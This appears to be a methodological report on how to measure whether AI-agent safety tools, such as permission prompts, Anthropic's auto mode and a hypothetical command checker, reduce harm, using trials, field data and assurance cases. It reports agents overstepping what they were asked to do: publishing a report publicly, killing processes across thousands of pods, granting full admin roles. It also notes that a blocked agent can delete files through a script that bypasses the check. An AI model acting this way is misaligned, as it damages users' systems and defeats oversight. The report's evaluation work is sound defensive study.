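|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89 per cent, a difference of 75 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 73 to 78). McNemar's test uses only the 806 cases in which they disagreed. Auto mode alone stopped the command in 800 of these and the testers alone in 6, a split that chance cannot explain.

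Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. People call this decline approval fatigue, but some of it may have another cause. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

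### How far the result carries

Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-block rate.

Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used. Suppose there were 50, each shown to about 21 testers, and auto mode always gave the same result for the same command. The 89 per cent it blocked would then be based on 50 independent results, with a confidence interval of roughly 77 to 95 per cent. That is still far above the testers' rate. Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

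The testers' 13.6 per cent is a weaker guide to how developers behave at work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted. Of the 107 practitioners surveyed about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People guarding their own files would probably refuse more often than the testers did, but they would have to refuse more than six times as often to match auto mode.

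A rough estimate of how often people catch harmful commands can change which tool a company should buy. In the earlier invented comparison, confirmation prompts cut losses from 11 to 1 per 10,000 sessions, so the library could prevent at most one more. If users refuse only 13.6 per cent of harmful commands, prompts alone would cut losses to about 9.5, and adding the library would prevent nearly eight more.

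### Approval rates and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Two users who each approve 97 per cent can also differ greatly in how much harm they stop. A user who refuses the harmful prompt and 29 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently stops all of the harm, while a user who refuses 30 prompts at random stops 3 per cent of it on average.

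Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, without seeing any danger in it. A plan also gives them more to judge than a command prompt does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of agent security, found that the most common prompts, which show a raw command on a single line, carry the least information. Testers could separate these two explanations for the rejections by putting the same harmful step in a plan for half of the users and in a command prompt for the other half.

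Asking users how carefully they read prompts is not much better than counting approvals. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time.

### Independent studies of oversight

The independent study most like Anthropic's found much better detection, though it was still far from complete. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

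| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved 46 per cent of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make users more likely to refuse.

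The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. This group's result is less reliable than the others because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

Several differences could explain why these participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and sessions were short. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to expect them, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command. The harm was also milder. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few people would mind.

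People also miss errors when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers tasks in which a coding agent sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the failures with a confidence rating, they were confident that the code met the requirements, giving a 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others.

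A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A better display can save time without improving accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned how a web-browsing agent presents its work and tested the result with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Evaluating the display by users' speed or confidence would therefore have made it look successful.

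The most favourable result comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 people dealt with manipulative websites, either alone or while supervising an agent. With the agent, they avoided manipulation more often on ten of the 16 kinds of trick, less often on two and equally often on four. They often succeeded by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, though they reported noticing slightly fewer tricks than when they worked alone. The study compared supervised agents with unaided people, so it does not show how much supervision improved on the agent working alone.

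### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used similar prompts for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Doctors may override alerts even when the danger is serious. Prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88 per cent of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

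Many of these overrides were justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven needed action before the patient's next regular visit. But the five studies in the review that examined harm all linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

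Alert fatigue seems to depend on how many alerts people receive and how repetitive they are. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and those who received more repeats also accepted fewer. Seeing more patients was not linked to lower acceptance. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, so people do not always tire of a prompt over time. A coding tool might therefore reduce fatigue more by removing repeated prompts than by changing how they look.

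Redesigning safety alerts has helped hospitals, with some complications. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts where the software ranked alerts by severity, but only 34 per cent where it did not. A rate of exactly 100 per cent may mean that clinicians could not override those alerts and the software itself blocked the prescriptions. Forcing compliance can also cause harm. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describe a trial of an alert that was almost impossible to override. The trial ended early after some patients received a necessary antibiotic late or had their blood thinner stopped by mistake.

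Alerts can be useful even when their override rate is high. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. A smaller share of the randomised trials found an improvement (8 of 13), and most of the studies had quality problems. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

Hospitals can also mistake verification for validation. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a member of one hospital system's information staff explained that the first test of an alert is whether it appears when it should. The same person considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20 per cent of the time. Clinicians at the hospital said that even helpful alerts often did not change what they did.

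### What a fair test of a prompt records

The main measurement is detection, the share of harmful commands that users refuse. Harmful commands are too rare in real use to measure this, so testers have to plant some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers wrong proposals, which the system intercepts before they can take effect. Testers should also record how often users refuse harmless commands.

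Planted commands should be rare, ideally one per person, because a user who catches one may watch more closely for the next. They should appear at a random point in the user's own work, so that testers can relate detection to the number of earlier prompts. Suppose a company expects detection to fall from 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent late in it. By the formula for comparing two groups, it needs about 103 people in each group for 80 per cent power. That is 206 in total, slightly more than the company with 200 developers has.

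Review time is both a burden on the person approving actions and a sign of how much attention they are paying. The people who approved every action in Yan's study took about 8 seconds per prompt. At that pace, a developer who answered 100 prompts a day would spend about 13 minutes on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two warning signs: review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and review times that do not rise for more complex actions.

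Testers also need to record what people do to avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that users had approved everything automatically in 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

A trial that excludes users who turn approval prompts off will overstate the prompts' benefit. If prompts are off in a quarter of sessions, and users refuse 13.6 per cent of harmful commands in the rest, the prompts stop only about 10 per cent of harmful commands overall, assuming that such commands are equally common in both groups of sessions. Testers should therefore count every user who was given the version with prompts, including those who turned them off on the first day.

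## Measuring outcomes after deployment

Once people use a safety tool in their ordinary work, a company can count real losses instead of predicting them from a test environment. It still has to estimate how many losses would have occurred without the tool. Some methods of estimating this are much weaker than others, but they are cheaper and more common.

### Incidents and before-and-after counts

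Stories of narrow escapes are the easiest evidence to collect. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode, its automated permission check, stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
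- An agent with instructions to set up read-only access to billing tried to grant a role with full administrative control.

These cases show that agents make serious mistakes in real work and that the tool can catch them, but not how often it does or whether an engineer would have refused the same commands if asked to approve them. Anecdotes are more useful for refuting claims, since a single lost database disproves the claim that a tool makes such losses impossible.

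Counting blocked actions adds little evidence that a safety tool works, because the count includes false blocks. The software company Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) calls this "evidence the classifier is doing real work", but false blocks alone could produce that figure. At the false-block rate of 0.4 per cent that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10 per cent chance of at least one denial.

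A before-and-after count at least measures harm. *FIRE* (2026) reports such a count for guardrails around software experiments that run against live systems. Exposure was about equal, with 46 per cent of the experiments run before the rollout and 46 per cent after it. Faults still occurred after the rollout, but the researchers recorded no burden from them. They describe this as containment and say it is "not a causal estimate" of any reduction in the underlying fault rate due to the guardrails.

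Comparing incident counts before and after a safety tool is installed gives weak evidence of its effect, because other things change too. A new model may delete fewer files than the old one, whatever tool checks its commands. Companies also tend to buy safety tools after a bad month. If a company normally loses two files a month and installs a tool after losing six, it will probably lose fewer the next month even if the tool does nothing.

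### Comparing users with non-users

Comparing users and non-users over the same months accounts for changes over time, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Figures from Meta illustrate how large those differences can be. Meta's RADAR system reviews proposed code changes automatically and can merge them without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, some written by AI agents. These changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

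But RADAR mainly handles changes that a separate risk model scores as fairly safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which that model flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 times the average rate, and the rest at 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 times, a 13.5-fold difference before any review. RADAR's usual cut-offs are much stricter and it applies further filters, so selection may explain most of the fiftyfold difference. Meta could test this by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

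### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default, Anthropic compared it with manual approval in real use. The comparison used sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the action and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action, 7 was harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible, company-wide harm.

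Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This is the most direct published evidence that a permission checker reduces harm in real use, and it agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

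Users chose which mode to work in, and some chose according to the risk. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual approval sessions would give the agent more opportunities to damage a production database, and a larger share of them would involve serious harm even if manual approval and auto mode were equally good at preventing it. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would bias the comparison the other way by giving the agent more chances to cause harm in each session.

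The effect of the grading model's errors depends on whether its error rates are the same in both modes. Suppose that in both modes it misses 10 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. By the formula for grader errors given earlier, the true shares of harmful sessions would be about 6.0 per cent in manual mode and 1.6 per cent in auto mode, so the published figures would understate auto mode's advantage. But if the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless manual sessions and still only 1 per cent of harmless auto mode sessions, its errors could produce the whole published gap even though the true share was 1.6 per cent in both modes.

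The model's error rate could plausibly differ between modes because the model had to judge what the user had asked for. People who plan to leave an agent alone may write fuller instructions, which makes permission easier to find in the record. Anthropic could check this by having people grade a random sample from each mode without telling them the mode.

The restriction to flagged sessions is the biggest problem, because the share of harmful sessions can fall while their total number rises. The number of flagged sessions in this example is invented.

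| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions among those flagged | about 6 | about 7 |

Auto mode has fewer harmful flagged sessions in total only if its sessions are flagged less than 6.3 / 2.4 ≈ 2.6 times as often. Anthropic does not say how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode, or why. If it flags blocked attempts, for example, auto mode could have many flagged sessions in which nothing went wrong. Both columns also leave out harmful sessions that the pipeline never flagged. To estimate how many there were, Anthropic would have to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions.

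### More sessions and longer ones

Even an accurate figure for harm per session leaves out how much people use their agents:

total harm = number of sessions × harm per session

If harm per session falls by 60 per cent but people run three times as many sessions, total harm rises by 20 per cent (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). Total harm falls only if the number of sessions stays below 2.5 times its earlier level.

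Auto mode seems to change how people work. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, usually has three or four sessions open at once and left one agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Longer sessions also complicate measurement, because harm per session can rise while harm per action falls.

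A company should report both total harm and harm per completed task. If sessions and useful work both triple, the company may be willing to accept 20 per cent more total harm. Customers whose records the agents can delete get less of the benefit and may care more about the total.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). It does not say whether the comparison is with other users or with the same people earlier, and productive developers may be more likely to adopt auto mode. The figure does not imply that total harm rose by 25 per cent. If the number of sessions rose by that much, a fall of more than 20 per cent in harm per session would still reduce total harm, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But sessions may have risen by more than pull requests did, since even long sessions can produce nothing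 worth shipping.

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the tool checks real actions and records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Suppose the command checker runs silently for 10,000 sessions in which agents lose 11 files, and its log shows that it would have blocked 9 of the 11 commands responsible. Blocking those commands would have prevented at most nine losses. The real benefit could be smaller, depending on how agents and people react to the tool, which silent running cannot measure.

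Running a tool silently on live traffic, without acting on its decisions, is very good at forecasting how often the tool will interrupt people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens conversations for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In a month-long silent run on real Claude traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. Its fast first stage passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a slower classifier, which helps to predict running costs. These figures don't measure how many of the queries it would have refused were dangerous.

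### Staggered rollouts

A company that cannot install a tool everywhere at once can use the delay to make a comparison. Suppose one team gets the library in March and its losses fall from 11 to 4 per 10,000 sessions. Over the same months, a team still waiting for it goes from 10 to 7, perhaps because both teams have received a better model. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

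(4 − 11) − (7 − 10) = −4 losses per 10,000 sessions

An evaluator who compared only the first team's losses before and after would have concluded that the library prevented seven. Comparing the first team's change with the second team's is what economists call difference-in-differences. This method assumes that, without the library, both teams' losses would have changed by the same amount, which is easier to believe if a lottery decided which team got the library first.

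Anthropic staggered its rollout of auto mode as the default but did not randomize it. The rollout began on 14 August 2026 with individual and team plans, with enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers to follow later. These groups do different work, so their losses might have diverged even without auto mode. Randomizing start dates within each plan would have given much better evidence for little extra effort.

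### Random assignment

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. The company also has to decide whether to randomize sessions, developers or teams. Randomizing sessions is efficient, but developers who never know whether the library is on cannot come to rely on it. Randomizing developers or teams also captures changes in their habits, so the result is closer to the effect of adopting the tool.

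This needs more sessions because one developer's sessions tend to resemble each other. With *m* sessions per developer and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of sessions is multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 200 sessions per developer and a correlation of only 0.01 between sessions from the same developer, the trial needs about three times as many sessions, and therefore developers, as it would if sessions were independent. Rare harms already require large samples before this increase.

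If the company wants to leave the choice to its developers, it can randomise an invitation instead. Suppose 60 per cent of invited developers turn the library on, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and invited developers lose 6 files per 10,000 sessions while the others lose 8. The invitation changed the behaviour of 40 per cent of developers. If the invitation affected losses only through the library, the library prevented 2 / 0.40 = 5 losses per 10,000 sessions among the developers who turned it on because they were invited. Anthropic's rollout included a one-time prompt asking some users whether they wanted to switch to auto mode, and showing it to a random half would have been an experiment of this kind.

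### When a company may withhold a tool

Withholding a tool is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps and the people without it keep their usual protection. Medical trials follow the same principle. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which the control group still had standard double reading, where two radiologists examine each image. The retailer's control group would likewise keep the current practice, in which engineers review and run each change.

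Withholding a tool from a control group is hard to justify when there is good evidence that it prevents severe harm, or when the harm could fall on outsiders, such as customers, who never agreed to take part. A company can still compare two versions of the tool, or two thresholds, without leaving anyone unprotected. A staggered rollout raises fewer objections if the company could not have installed the tool faster. Silent running needs the same care as a control group, because the company knowingly lets through commands that the tool would have blocked.

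Any trial with real losses also needs a rule, set in advance, for stopping early if one group does much worse.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes are a well-documented case of a car safety device that passed its tests but changed outcomes much less than engineers expected. They keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Between 1988 and 1991, US government engineers tested vehicles with the system on and off. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports that vehicles with four-wheel anti-lock brakes did not swing sideways in any of 494 straight-line stops. With the system off, they swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on one slippery surface.

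The first crash data were puzzling. Analysts compared cars from the last two model years without the brakes with cars from the first two model years that had them. To adjust for differences in the number of cars on the road, they divided the number of fatal run-off-road crashes by the number of fatal dry-road collisions between vehicles, which the brakes hardly affected.

| Fatal crashes, 1989–1993 | Run-off-road | Dry-road collisions | Ratio |
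|---|---|---|---|
| Without anti-lock brakes | 431 | 1,021 | 0.422 |
| With anti-lock brakes | 463 | 858 | 0.540 |

The ratio was 28 per cent higher with anti-lock brakes. Kahane and Dang had far more data, covering 1995 to 2007, and found smaller effects.

| Change with four-wheel anti-lock brakes | Cars | Light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |
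| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | +6% (not significant) |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | −14% |
| All crashes, including nonfatal ones | −6% | −8% |

The brakes were therefore useful, but they did not reduce deaths overall. Researchers found little evidence for the popular explanation that drivers took more risks because they trusted the brakes. A study by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, found that brake type had no significant effect on observed driving speeds. A better-supported possibility is that many ordinary drivers pumped the pedal or let go when it vibrated, while expert test drivers kept firm pressure on it. Public education began in 1995 and may account for some of the improvement. Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the remaining increase in run-off-road crashes.

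Anti-lock brakes became more valuable as part of electronic stability control, which uses the same components to brake individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Stability control cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by an estimated 36 per cent. Combining this with the 9 per cent increase from anti-lock brakes alone gives about 30 per cent fewer such crashes than with neither system (1 − 1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.30).

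The method is useful for agents too. Many cars got air bags at about the same time as anti-lock brakes, so comparing deaths before and after would have overstated the brakes' effect by including lives that air bags saved. A company can guard against a similar mistake by tracking a harm that its tool does not check for. The command checker, for instance, ignores overwritten files. If deletions outside the project fall from 20 to 8 while overwritten files fall from 10 to 8, the ratio of deletions to overwritten files halves, so the estimated effect is a 50 per cent reduction, not the 60 per cent that the deletions alone suggest.

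### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious places on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to look at again. Like a permission prompt, it works only through a person's judgment. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the same 120 cases with and without the software. They identified the cancer in 42.1 per cent of readings with it, compared with 32.2 per cent without it. They also recalled women without cancer for further tests more often, in 23.9 per cent of readings compared with 16.9 per cent.

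About one in four of those cases was a cancer. In ordinary screening the share is far lower, and the benefit did not appear. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, summarises a study of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 US centres, where about 1 woman in 90 received a cancer diagnosis within a year of screening. At the 25 centres that adopted the software, the share of cancers detected did not change, while the recall rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. By then, almost three quarters of US screening mammograms used the software. Because cancer was so rare, nearly all the software's marks must have been false alarms, and radiologists may have learned to dismiss them.

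A randomised trial had a more favourable result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) assigned 31,057 women in England to two readers, one reader with the software, or both. One reader with the software performed about as well as two readers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*. This does not contradict the US result, because the comparators differed. Software that adds little to a reader's accuracy may still let a clinic drop the second reader if that reader also adds little.

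Newer AI systems have done better. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each image and also marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

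The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI may not have reduced interval cancers. But the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the confidence interval rules out anything larger. The retailer's limit on extra losses would work the same way.

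### Field evidence on other agent tools

Most published reports from real use measure convenience or error rates but not harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

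Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, but the sample does not show whether the seven denied actions would have done damage. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The check denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports false-block rates below 1 per cent and false-allow rates below 2 per cent for various agents in production, but it also does not report whether users came to less harm.

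As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned an agent safety tool in ordinary work and measured harm. Most field reports come from companies describing their own tools, and none reports that a tool made no difference. Laboratory trials such as OSGuard's have found little or no benefit. Some field trials would probably find the same, but vendors have little reason to publish such a result.

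## Reporting the two claims separately and keeping them current

An assurance case is a written argument from evidence to a claim, laid out so that a reader can dispute each step. When the claim is about safety, engineers often call the argument a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to show that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". The case for a safety tool needs two branches, one for the claim that the tool meets its specification and one for the claim that it improves outcomes in a stated context of use. With separate branches, a reader is less likely to take thousands of passed tests as evidence that users lose fewer files with the tool.

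### The parts of an assurance case

The main claim goes at the top, and the author splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. Evidence supports the smallest claims. A warrant states what a step in the argument depends on, and a defeater records something that could undermine a claim. For the command checker, one warrant is that the harness sends every shell command to the library. One defeater is that a blocked agent may delete the same files with a Python script.

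RobotCorp's top claim is that its agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Experience alone could not support this claim, because by the rule of three RobotCorp would need about 30,000 independent three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years of use by one agent. The case must therefore rest on evidence about the agent's controls, much of which does not exist yet. This is acknowledged in the text, where the argument is only that RobotCorp could make the case once it has built and tested the controls.

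Assumptions are easier to challenge when the author writes them as claims. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, did this for an AI assistant whose developer pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get past its safeguards. The red team's results support the top claim only if four other claims are true:

- The test requests are representative of what real attackers would ask for.
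- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
- The testers are more competent, on average, than the novice attackers the case is about.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.

Each of these has its own number in the case, so a reader can see which ones lack evidence.

### A completed example

The following case is for version 2.3 of the command checker, and all its figures are hypothetical. The context of use is one coding agent in one harness, on the laptops of 200 developers who have backups but no confirmation prompts. The only threat is the agent's own mistakes.

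The library cannot always determine which folder a variable refers to, so its makers have replaced the word "every" in the specification with error limits. Of the commands this agent proposes, the specification allows the library to miss at most 1 per cent of those that would delete a file outside the project, and to block at most 1 per cent of those that the rules permit. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

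**Branch 1: version 2.3 meets its specification**

| Evidence | Result | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the core check | It allows no deletion outside the project | The list of files to delete is complete | The proof leaves out the code that builds the list |
| 3,000 forbidden deletions | 6 allowed: 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) | The sample resembles the agent's real commands | All 6 named a folder with a variable |
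| 5,000 permitted commands | 30 blocked: 0.6% (0.4–0.9%) | As above | Few had unusual file names |
| 1,000 deletions in the kernel's records | 940 went through the library: 94% (92–95%) | Developers keep the default settings | The agent's own scripts made the other 60 |

**Branch 2: the library at least halves file losses, and finished tasks fall by no more than two percentage points**

| Evidence | Result | Assumption | Gap |
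|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated tasks with a hazard, run with the library on and off | Losses in 8% of tasks with it off and 3% with it on | The hazards resemble real ones | The reduction could be less than half |
| 1,500 ordinary simulated tasks, run both ways | Finished tasks fell by 1.0 point (from a 2.7-point fall to a 0.7-point rise) | Simulated users behave like staff | The fall could exceed two points |
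| Real use | No results | None | Nobody knows the real loss rate or how developers' habits will change |

The evidence supports the first branch, because both error rates are below 1 per cent even at the upper ends of their intervals. Coverage is the larger weakness. If forbidden deletions reach the library as often as other deletions, about 60 in every 1,000 never reach it, and the library misses about 2 of the rest.

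The second branch is incomplete. In the hazard tasks, the agent lost files on 30 tasks only with the library off, on 5 only with it on, and on 10 both ways. The difference and its standard error are:

difference = (30 − 5) / 500 = 5.0 points

standard error = √(30 + 5 − 25² / 500) / 500 ≈ 1.16 points

The library therefore prevented losses in an estimated 2.7 to 7.3 per cent of these tasks, which chance cannot plausibly explain. In relative terms, losses fell by 62 per cent, with an interval of about 40 to 77 per cent. The makers have good evidence that the library reduces losses in the simulation, but they have not shown that it halves them, and they have no evidence from real use.

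### What the maker may publish

The strongest sentence that this evidence supports is:

> Version 2.3 met its specification in our tests. In 500 simulated tasks designed to provoke mistakes, one coding agent lost files in 3 per cent of them with the library and 8 per cent without it. We have no results from real use.

The library blocks 99.8 per cent of the forbidden deletions that reach it. With 94 per cent coverage, it blocks about 0.94 × 0.998 = 93.8 per cent of all forbidden deletions, so the claim "Blocks 99.8 per cent of dangerous deletions" would be misleading. The reduction in harm was smaller, with losses in the trial falling by only 62 per cent. Some agents found another way to delete the file, and some lost files inside the project, where the rules permit deletion.

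"Cuts file losses by more than half" is too strong, because the true reduction could be 40 per cent even on the test tasks. Readers also need to know that the makers designed the tasks to provoke mistakes and that the agent ran without confirmation prompts.

*DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for evidence about AI agents, deliberately degrades the evidence behind a claim and measures an "overclaim rate". A maker can do a similar test by hand, crossing out one row of the case and checking whether the advertisement would have to change. The claim of 99.8 per cent would not have to change if the coverage row were crossed out, so it never took coverage into account.

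The maker should also publish how the tool hinders its users' work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting false-positive rates on harmless prompts. The command checker's maker should likewise print the 0.6 per cent false-block rate and the possible 2.7-point fall in finished tasks beside the sentence about file losses.

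### When a change reopens the case

An assurance case can stay on file long after its evidence is out of date. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) warn that systems can still appear compliant after their tools or workflows have changed. They reviewed 262 papers on validating agents, of which only 14 were mainly about change over time, compared with 105 about agents' behaviour. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. The review found many methods for monitoring a system but little guidance on when a change makes earlier evidence invalid.

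For the command checker, the two branches give different answers.

| Change | Branch 1: specification | Branch 2: outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| New library code | Repeat the proof and the tests | Reopen if any verdict, message or delay changes |
| New harness version or settings | Measure coverage again | Reopen if coverage or other protections change |
| New model behind the agent | Draw a new sample of commands | Reopen |
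| New user group | Check their settings | Reopen |
| New mix of tasks | Draw a new sample of commands | Reopen |
| New threat, such as planted instructions | Test the threat if the specification covers it | Reopen |
| Backups removed | Nothing | Reopen |

The proof concerns only the library's code, so it still holds when the agent's model changes. But the specification's error limits refer to the commands that this agent proposes, and a new model may propose different ones. For the same reason, the results on file losses no longer apply.

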